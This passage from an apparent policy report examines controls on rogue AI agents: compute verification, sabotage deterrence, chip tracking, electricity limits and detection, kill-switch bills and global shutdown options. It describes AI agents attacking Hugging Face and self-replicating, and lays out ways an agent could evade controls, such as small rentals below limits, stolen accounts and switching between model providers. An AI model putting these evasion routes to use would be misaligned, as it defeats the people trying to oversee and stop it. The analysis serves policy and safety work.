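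Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating a random sample of it. The developer would save the weights at regular intervals. For each sampled interval, the inspectors would repeat the training from one saved copy and check whether the result matched the next. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false interval about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For a run with 10,000 intervals, the inspectors would repeat only 0.6% of the work.

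Inspectors would still have to decide how large a mismatch to accept, because training rarely produces exactly the same numbers twice. They would also learn nothing about a second cluster that the developer never declared, so this kind of checking depends on the register.

Rival governments also object that an inspector who reads the code may learn military or commercial secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AI system inspect the site and report only whether it complies, an idea they call speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, and a rogue agent able to tamper with it could avoid detection by falsifying its report.

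### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would keep a promise to pause, partly because nobody can yet verify compliance. They expect threats of sabotage to restrain countries more effectively. If one country raced towards superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it lost control of the system or kept control and used it against them. Each rival therefore has a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

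The threats would escalate in steps, from spying to covert interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants would come next, followed by physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting large data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on what each step means. They think rivals would accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake.

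The main objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual and takes place in buildings that also serve ordinary customers. A government might bomb a harmless project, or wait until a dangerous system has already been copied elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining the thresholds is hard and has no purely technical solution.

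The paper recommends covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which hides the cause. That weakens sabotage as a deterrent, because a developer that blames bad luck receives no warning and will repair the damage and continue. Sabotage could still delay a project, but a stable standoff would require reliable information about rivals' projects, which verification is supposed to provide.

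Threats might also discourage a government from releasing a dangerous agent. They would do little about copies already spread across other countries' data centres, because attacking those data centres would harm their owners and customers.

### When the customer is a rogue agent

An agent that tried to build a large cluster would run into many of these controls. If it set up a front company in Malaysia and ordered 1,000 H100s, the seller would need an export licence and would have to ask about the buyer. MIRI's draft treaty would also require the company to keep that many chips in a monitored facility. Renting 1,000 chips through a Chinese-owned company would exceed the limit in the November rule.

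An agent that only has to keep itself running needs much less. An eight-chip server is about 1% of the November limit, so even 90 of them would stay below it. The limit does not apply at all if the customer appears to be an ordinary company in an unrestricted country. A cloud company might still notice a strange payment or a new customer with odd traffic, but no export rule requires it to look for these signs.

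Stolen accounts are even harder to catch, because the real customer has already passed the identity check. Location data would help little, as the July attack shows, because every chip in the machines the agents took over could have been where its owner had declared it. A monitor that compared each customer's current activity with their usual activity would be more likely to detect such a takeover.

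A requirement to put tracking mechanisms in new chips would not cover the chips already in circulation. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and every new chip had a tracking mechanism, chips sold before the requirement would make up 40% of total computing power after one year (1 ÷ 2.5), 16% after two and 6% after three. Leaving 6% untracked might be tolerable for enforcing a cap on the largest training runs, but an agent looking for eight chips would still have an enormous number to choose from.

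A system that kept 97% of the world's AI compute out of smugglers' hands would seriously hamper a country trying to match American companies. But the remaining 3%, on Epoch AI's central estimate, is equivalent to more than 80,000 eight-chip servers. Some capable models also run on consumer graphics cards, which the Chip Security Act does not cover. Tracking chips can therefore slow a rogue agent's growth to a very large scale, but it is a poor way to find the agent's first copies.

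### Privacy and concentrated control

Governments could try to catch small rentals by requiring identity checks at a much lower limit. This would cover university laboratories, start-ups and individual programmers, and cloud companies would have to store their identity documents and perhaps records of what they ran. Hackers could steal those files, and a government could use them to find out which journalists or political opponents were renting computers. An agent with a stolen account would still pass the checks. Checks are much easier to justify for the largest clusters, which have few customers, most of them companies whose purchases already leave extensive records.

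Location signals from data-centre chips reveal little about any individual, but the software that sends them could introduce new security flaws. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department must study that risk before it requires stronger mechanisms, and must also accommodate countries with strict data-protection laws.

Hendrycks and colleagues favour chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their permission. This could disable smuggled chips, but whoever ran the authority could also cut off a foreign hospital or a commercial rival, and an AI agent that broke into the authority's systems could approve stolen chips. Splitting the power to refuse permission among several independent bodies would reduce both dangers but slow decisions.

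Some opponents of export controls say they would concentrate power and open the way to a world government. Hendrycks and colleagues call that position neither credible nor coherent, but the current rules give some support to a narrower version of it. American-owned recipients in the five newly restricted countries need no licence if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), while their local competitors must apply for one. The exemption makes supervision easier for the US government, and it gives the largest American cloud companies an advantage that has little to do with how safely they run AI systems.

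## Limits on electricity and data-centre construction

A smuggler can hide a chip in a warehouse, but running it takes electricity. Tens of thousands of working chips need a large grid connection or their own power station, and both are hard to build quickly or in secret. Governments could therefore restrain AI by limiting how much electricity data centres use or by stopping companies from building more of them. Texas, New York and dozens of American communities have already adopted such limits, almost always for reasons unrelated to rogue AI.

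### The electricity behind a training run

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. The run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the run consumes about 97 gigawatt-hours. Over 100 days that is a steady 40 megawatts (MW), for about 29,000 chips.

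Current hardware gives similar results. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW for computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 1.1 with a generous allowance for cooling. The same 100-day run would therefore need about 33 MW at Colossus 2 and 60 MW at Horinger.

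The largest sites have far more power than this. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing hardware at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site could draw about 1,037 MW in November 2026, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2 and 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. At full power, including cooling, New Carlisle would use 97 gigawatt-hours in just over three days.

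The power needed also depends on how long a developer is willing to wait:

| Size of training run | Electricity used | Power needed for 100 days | Power needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's cap) | 972 GWh | 405 MW | 111 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California and New York) | 97 GWh | 40 MW | 11 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 9.7 GWh | 4 MW | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | 1 GWh | 0.4 MW | 0.1 MW |

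A power limit restricts how fast a developer can train a model, but a patient developer can still reach the same total computation. It also cannot replace a strict training cap such as MIRI's, because a limit low enough to enforce that cap would shut down almost all traditional data centres. The International Energy Agency puts a traditional data centre at 10 to 25 MW, and its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes an industry much larger than AI training alone.

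Power limits are better suited to the very largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the biggest run could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s within two years. In 100 days, such a run would reach almost 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even with hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, it would need about 2,000 MW before cooling, which is nearly all the capacity planned for Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch AI tracks, which should be complete in 2028. A government that controlled the electricity supply could therefore prevent such a run or make it take much longer.

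### What an escaped population would use

An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as ten households use on average. A thousand servers, enough for the hypothetical population of 1,000 copies, would draw about 10 megawatts. In one building, they would look like a small traditional data centre, but if the copies ran on rented servers in many places, each server would account for only a tiny part of its owner's electricity bill.

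According to the IEA, the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55,000 MW. The thousand servers would account for 0.02% of that. Data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity.

A freeze on new grid connections would not affect copies of a rogue agent, because they would run on servers that already have power. A cap on a data centre's total electricity consumption would have little more effect. The owner would have to turn some customers away, but would have no particular reason to turn away the agent if it paid its bills.

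A limit could still affect an agent by raising the cost of renting servers. Electricity is a small part of that cost. At an illustrative 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, an eight-chip server uses about $24 of electricity a day, 5% of the $480 rent in the earlier example. A shortage of data centres could matter more. Each copy in that example earned $600 a day, so a 25% increase in rent would eliminate its surplus and stop the population from growing. However, universities and small companies would also pay the higher rent, and it would not affect an agent running on stolen machines.

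### Who has imposed limits, and why

The main American measures differ in size and purpose. The table's last column applies the earlier calculation to a site drawing exactly the threshold amount of power.

| Measure | Power threshold | Stated purpose | Time to train with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas pause on grid approvals | 75 MW | Grid reliability, prices, water | 54 days |
| New York pause on permits | 50 MW | Grid, bills, water, environment | 81 days |
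| Local caps, especially in the Midwest | Typically 25 MW | Grid, household bills | 162 days |
| Proposed federal moratorium | 20 MW for some sites, none for others | AI safety, jobs, bills, climate | 203 days |

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's main grid. In his letter to the regulators, Abbott (2026) warned that requests had reached about 474,000 MW, more than five times the grid's record demand. He wanted to protect affordable power, a reliable grid and water supplies, and did not mention AI safety. But he asked for each project's expected electricity use, its plans for on-site generation and the names of its owners, and an AI safety regulator would want much of the same information.

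The grid's operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. On 21 September Abbott also halted environmental permits. The permit pause ended in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

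The pause has stopped less construction than the 474,000 MW figure implies. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with a combined demand of about 302,000 MW, from its first group study. The state's chief utility regulator had already said that much of the requested load would never arrive.

New York acted three weeks before Texas. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres that can use at least 50 MW, unless their applications were already complete. According to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. It will end when officials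 complete a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

Voters have also imposed limits directly. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures on 3 November, and voters favoured new restrictions or requirements in 40 of them. Urbana, Ohio, considered banning new data centres except certain sites below 7.5 MW, a stricter proposal than most, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide freeze on sites of 20 MW or more in April, but the governor vetoed it.

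The federal proposal is the only one of these whose sponsors present it as a response to the dangers of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, describes it as a pause in AI development to ensure "the safety of humanity". Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which is separate from the later bill to ban superintelligence, would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release. Those laws would also have to protect workers, household bills and the climate, and let affected communities reject projects.

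The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its power use. It also covers sites above 20 MW with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by calling an AI site an ordinary data centre. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

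The bill's main weakness as a safety measure is that it leaves existing sites running. New Carlisle could go on training models with far more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill would still restrain growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a one-year halt would prevent capacity from growing to about 3.3 times its current level. The bill's effect would depend heavily on the meaning of "upgrading", which it does not define. If replacing old chips with faster ones did not count, companies could keep adding compute inside the same buildings.

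### Ways round a limit

A company can avoid a grid limit by generating its own electricity. The Texas grid pause exempts sites with their own gas turbines, as IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports. Mondaq's legal article *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT's process. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found in January that the biggest proposals were already for AI campuses of several thousand megawatts that would build and run their own off-grid power.

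The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because turbines fail and need maintenance and AI demand varies sharply. A 1,000 MW data centre would therefore need 1,300 to 1,700 MW of generators, and turbines are scarce. The IEA expects 15,000 to 27,000 MW of on-site gas to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but says most operators still prefer a grid connection. A government that wanted to limit the largest AI sites would have to regulate their power plants as well as their grid connections. Texas briefly did this through its permit freeze. However, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites a report by two campaign groups that the state had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects within days of Abbott's order. Abbott's press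 secretary denied that the state had approved any permits.

A company can also build somewhere else. The data-centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state (*New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). That would still protect New York's grid, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous training run that could move to Ohio. To limit relocation abroad, the federal bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. But the ban would apply only to exports for AI uses, so the front companies and resellers that already get chips into China could try to get around it.

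More efficient chips weaken a power limit even if everybody obeys it. On Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 gets roughly twice as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger. The IEA estimates that hardware and software improvements together have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. This estimate covers the use of finished models and not their training, but use is what matters for a rogue population. If the trend continued for a year, the thousand servers could do ten times as much of the same work on the same 10 MW.

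### Finding clusters by their electricity use

Power use may be more useful for detecting large clusters than for limiting them. Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is visible from above. Epoch AI looks for sites in company announcements, permits and satellite images, and sometimes uses drones or thermal cameras. When it does not know which chips a site holds, it estimates the site's power from the size of the cooling equipment. A company that goes off the grid to avoid a utility's records still has to build a power plant, and the IEA already tracks such projects by satellite.

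These methods become much less reliable as sites get smaller. Epoch AI focuses on sites planned to reach about 100 MW and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. A 40 MW site, enough for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, could easily go unnoticed among ordinary data centres.

Finding unauthorised work inside a known site is harder still. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW. On 6 November it cut its estimate for Horinger by 14 MW, more than the thousand servers would use.

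An exact meter would remove that uncertainty, but 10 MW would still be only about 1% of Colossus 2's capacity. According to the IEA, demand at AI data centres can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so a change of 1% would be easy to miss. The swings might help a grid operator distinguish an undeclared AI site from an office or a warehouse, but data-centre operators are installing batteries to smooth them, which would make such a site harder to identify.

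Inspectors could learn more by comparing electricity records with other evidence. If a company declared 10,000 chips but its site used enough power for 30,000, inspectors would have good reason to visit. Similarly, the owner of a server that should be idle could notice it drawing full power. Both comparisons depend on somebody knowing what the chips are supposed to be doing, so meters would work best alongside a register of large clusters.

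### Cutting the supply

Cutting off a site's electricity stops its chips almost at once, whereas limiting the supply slows what its owner can do over months or years. The utility can cut the power without understanding the software or having the owner's passwords. A Texas law from 2025, Senate Bill 6, already requires large new customers to accept disconnection in an emergency, according to Kern. It is meant to protect the grid during shortages, but disconnection would also stop a rogue agent running in the building.

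Cutting off a data centre's electricity is a crude way to stop an agent. If the agent occupied one 10 kW server at Colossus 2, the utility would have to cut off about 946 MW to stop it, and every other user of the site would lose service. The owner could unplug just that server if anyone knew which one it was. A power cut makes more sense when an agent has taken over so much of a site that the site's owner can no longer trust the controls, or when the owner refuses to stop a dangerous training run.

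Cutting power to a data centre would not erase the stored weights, so a developer could resume training from the last saved copy when the power returned. Copies of an agent in other buildings would keep running. Batteries or backup generators could keep the original site working for a time, and a utility cannot disconnect a site that was never on its grid. Limits that drive companies to build their own power plants therefore make an emergency cut-off harder, unless the permits for those plants require a way to cut the power.

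## Emergency shutdown powers

A kill switch is a maintained ability to throttle, suspend or shut down an AI system. Cutting a data centre's power is a simple form of it. But a company that runs the same model in many buildings has to stop it in all of them, and if copies have spread across the internet, thousands of computer owners might have to act.

| Where the system runs | Who can act | What they switch off | What survives |
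|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | The owner or the utility | The servers or their internet connection | Stored weights and copies in other buildings |
| One company's service | The developer and any cloud companies that host its model | The model's answers to all users | Downloaded or stolen weights, and harnesses that can use another model |
| Machines across the internet | Many owners, network companies and governments | Individual servers or large parts of the network | Copies nobody has found and copies that can run offline |

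### What each shutdown leaves running

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping an AI system in one building could be "trivially easy", because somebody could pull a plug or block its internet access. Blocking internet access also stops an agent whose harness runs in the building but whose model is hosted elsewhere, and it leaves the machines running so investigators can examine them.

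It may be harder to get the company to act. Shutting down a data centre interrupts every customer's work, which can lead to lawsuits and lost business. Vermeer pointed out that a company that isn't liable for the damage an agent does may have no rational reason to use its kill switch. Suppose a shutdown would cost the company $20 million, and there is a 10% chance that the agent would otherwise do $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so a shutdown is worthwhile overall. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $5 million, so it does better by leaving the agent running.

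A developer can also shut down every copy of a model that it hosts. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It restored them later that month, when the department lifted the restriction. The shutdown was company-wide, but neither model was trying to avoid it. The case also shows that an order aimed at some users can cut off all of them.

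Shutting down one company's model may not stop an agent that can switch to another company's. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness that lost its connection to OpenAI could switch to Anthropic, then to models hosted by Amazon, Google or xAI, and finally to a Chinese model. He said a harness might be only 20 to 30 lines of code and could sit anywhere on the internet. In his view, the only way to guarantee that a kill switch works is to shut down the whole internet.

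Nguyen is right that the model is replaceable, provided the agent has accounts with other companies or stolen keys to them. The replacement might still refuse to continue or do the work badly. Companies could make switching harder by warning one another about the agent's requests. His conclusion about the internet is less convincing. Investigators who found the server running the harness could shut it down without touching the rest of the network. A copy with its own weights could also keep running on a local machine even if the internet went down.

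### The AI Kill Switch Act

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of any copies or modified versions it controlled, but not of copies controlled by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

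Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $2.50 to $4 an hour for an H100 chip, the range implied by Air and colleagues' figures, $100 million would buy 25 to 40 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be about 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between the EU's threshold and California's. If cloud prices fell, developers could do more training before the bill applied.

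The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exempt every new model at first. If a company released a model in March 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December, its duties would begin only in 2028, when it might already have replaced the model. The Department of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

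Covered companies would have to remain able to stop the model from running, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it fewer chips, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill does not explicitly require companies to practise a shutdown.

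Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. One kind is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other kinds count however little harm they cause, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Some fairly minor deception could therefore count. Fifteen days is reasonable for preparing a report but much too long in an emergency. In Palisade's demonstration, a model spread to three more machines in under three hours.

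The department could act sooner if it learned of the incident another way. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, including a complete shutdown, after determining that a covered incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to notify affected users where practicable and preserve the weights and operating records. Keeping the weights would help investigators work out what went wrong, but someone could still steal them or restart the system.

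A company that broke the rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. The larger fine would be crippling for a company whose system earned $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But if the system earned more than $7.3 billion a year, its daily revenue would exceed the fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order requiring the company to comply.

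### Whether the bill would have covered the July attack

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so they probably drafted much of it without that case in mind. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised the possibility that the bill would not cover the attack.

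One obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July attack began during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its test continued throughout the attack.

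Roll Call reported that the attacking agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model that OpenAI had not released to customers, so part of the system might have qualified. GPT would still have had to meet the revenue test.

The reporting deadline would have done little to stop the agents. OpenAI linked the intrusion to them on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, ten days after it stopped using the research model behind most of the attack.

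There is good reason to exclude tests, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and companies might run fewer tests if every alarming result could lead to a government order. Congress could keep the exclusion for behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment and remove it once an agent reaches somebody else's systems. To cover a case like July's, Congress would also have to include models that companies use only internally.

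### Who should control the switch

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies to decide when to use it. He argued that an AI system able to improve itself repeatedly could, in the worst case, escape effective human control.

On 16 September Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to A News, Paul said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, which might affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into systems that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy rejected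 this because another study could cause further delay.

Paul's concern about scope is reasonable, and H.R. 9917 only partly addresses it. The cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most software, but the bill also covers companies that build a qualifying model into their own products, so it could apply to a very large medical-software company. Kennedy's concern about delay is also reasonable, but Congress could regulate the largest developers first while a committee studied other uses.

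Vermeer told USA Today that an AI company's own staff are better placed than government officials to act quickly and know whether a shutdown is necessary. That supports Kennedy's approach. But Vermeer's point about liability suggests that a company may hesitate even when its staff know they should act. It would make sense to require companies to use the switch in defined emergencies and let the government intervene if they didn't. H.R. 9917 provides for government intervention but does not clearly require companies to act before they receive an order.

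The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use before an incident occurs. The Secretary would first have to find that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary could use this power on an unreleased model during a test, but officials would have to recognise the danger in time, which OpenAI's own responders failed to do in June.

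An organisation cannot shut down an agent it doesn't know about, and the Stop Rogue AI Act addresses this earlier problem. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding and controlling agents. WLRN reports that the guidance would cover how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals about such controls. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 79% of organisations in the survey had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted. Kiteworks sells security software, so it benefits when such gaps look large.

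None of the four bills had become law by early December 2026:

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require a kill switch but leave its use to companies | Blocked from the Senate's fast track; Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September |
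| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Let Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Trahan is revising it, without Obernolte's agreement so far |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST write standards for controlling agents | Introduced in the House on 15 September |

Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will have to start again. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants H.R. 9917 passed before then. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among the leading proposals but found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to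 build new models.

### Stopping a system by mistake

A mistaken shutdown would harm the people who relied on the system without preventing anything. A hospital that used a model to summarise patients' records could go back to reading them in full, though this would take staff longer. If it depended on a model to check drug doses, it might not have enough pharmacists to take over that day.

Businesses would face similar problems. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt work overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller firms to be more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. These are predictions from people who sell security products, and the article includes no estimate of the losses.

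The length of a mistaken shutdown matters as much as its daily cost. Suppose a shutdown would cost users $200 million a day, and a rogue system left running would do $10 billion of damage. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 2% ($200 million ÷ $10 billion). Under H.R. 9917, the company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have another five days to answer, with the order in force throughout. If both sides used all their time, a mistaken shutdown could last seven days and cost $1.4 billion even if the department agreed to reverse it, so the chance of damage would have to be above 14% to justify the order.

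If the department did not answer, the bill would treat its silence as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A faster review would limit the harm from a false alarm and so make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Milder measures would do the same. For example, if the danger came from an agent's ability to run code, the company could disable that ability while the model continued to answer a hospital's written questions.

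Customers would also need a replacement. An earlier version of the same model would probably be easiest, but it might share the fault that caused the shutdown. Another company's model might not share it, but that company might lack the chips to serve thousands of new customers at once. Barlet advises firms to avoid relying on one supplier. The ability to switch models makes a rogue agent harder to stop, but it would also help a hospital keep working during a shutdown.

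A shutdown could also remove a defence against cyberattacks. Derek Bambauer, a colleague of Nguyen's, told USA Today that AI can find and fix flaws in existing software, and that a kill switch could take this help away. He also warned that the legislation might make foreign competitors' models more attractive. The concern about defence is strongest when the same model is attacking some computers and protecting others. Officials would then have to weigh the attacks a shutdown would stop against those it would allow, probably within hours.

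### Options against a system spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The options it covers are nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but thinks they would probably be better if officials knew which machines to target.

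A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and a large data centre might have similar protection. Electricity networks are more vulnerable because long wires pick up more energy, so the pulse might cut off people's power without destroying the targeted chips.

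Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the option might not be viable, since the attack would have to do more harm to the AI than to people's ability to respond.

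Shutting down the internet would cause less physical destruction but would also be very difficult. Vermeer considered three methods:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing how to reach the addresses they control. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but the United States would have to direct nearly all these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
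- Operators could shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 operators are based in the United States, so this is more practical. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could keep using numerical addresses.
- People could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchanges, but disabling the 10 or 20 largest, along with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still carry some of it.

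All three methods would interfere with payments, public safety and industrial control systems. They would also leave the AI running on machines it already occupied. People would then have to find and remove those copies without internet access.

The specialised AI tools would do less damage if they worked. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete its copies. A hunter might have an advantage because governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its chips. But a hunter with enough independence to win might be hard to control. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, although both tools remain speculative.

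Vermeer suggests that governments might release the AI tools before shutting down parts of the internet. Shutting those parts down first could prevent the tools from reaching the machines they were supposed to clean.

Governments would also have to establish where an attack came from. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution was a key need in shaping the international response. A mistake could lead officials to shut down the wrong company's model or blame another country for the attack.

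Vermeer concluded that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. They could agree who would check a warning, which networks and data centres would disconnect, and how hospitals would keep working. Many owners could then shut down their own machines at about the same time, which would do much less damage than one country trying to disable the whole internet.

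## Whether limits work better when imposed early

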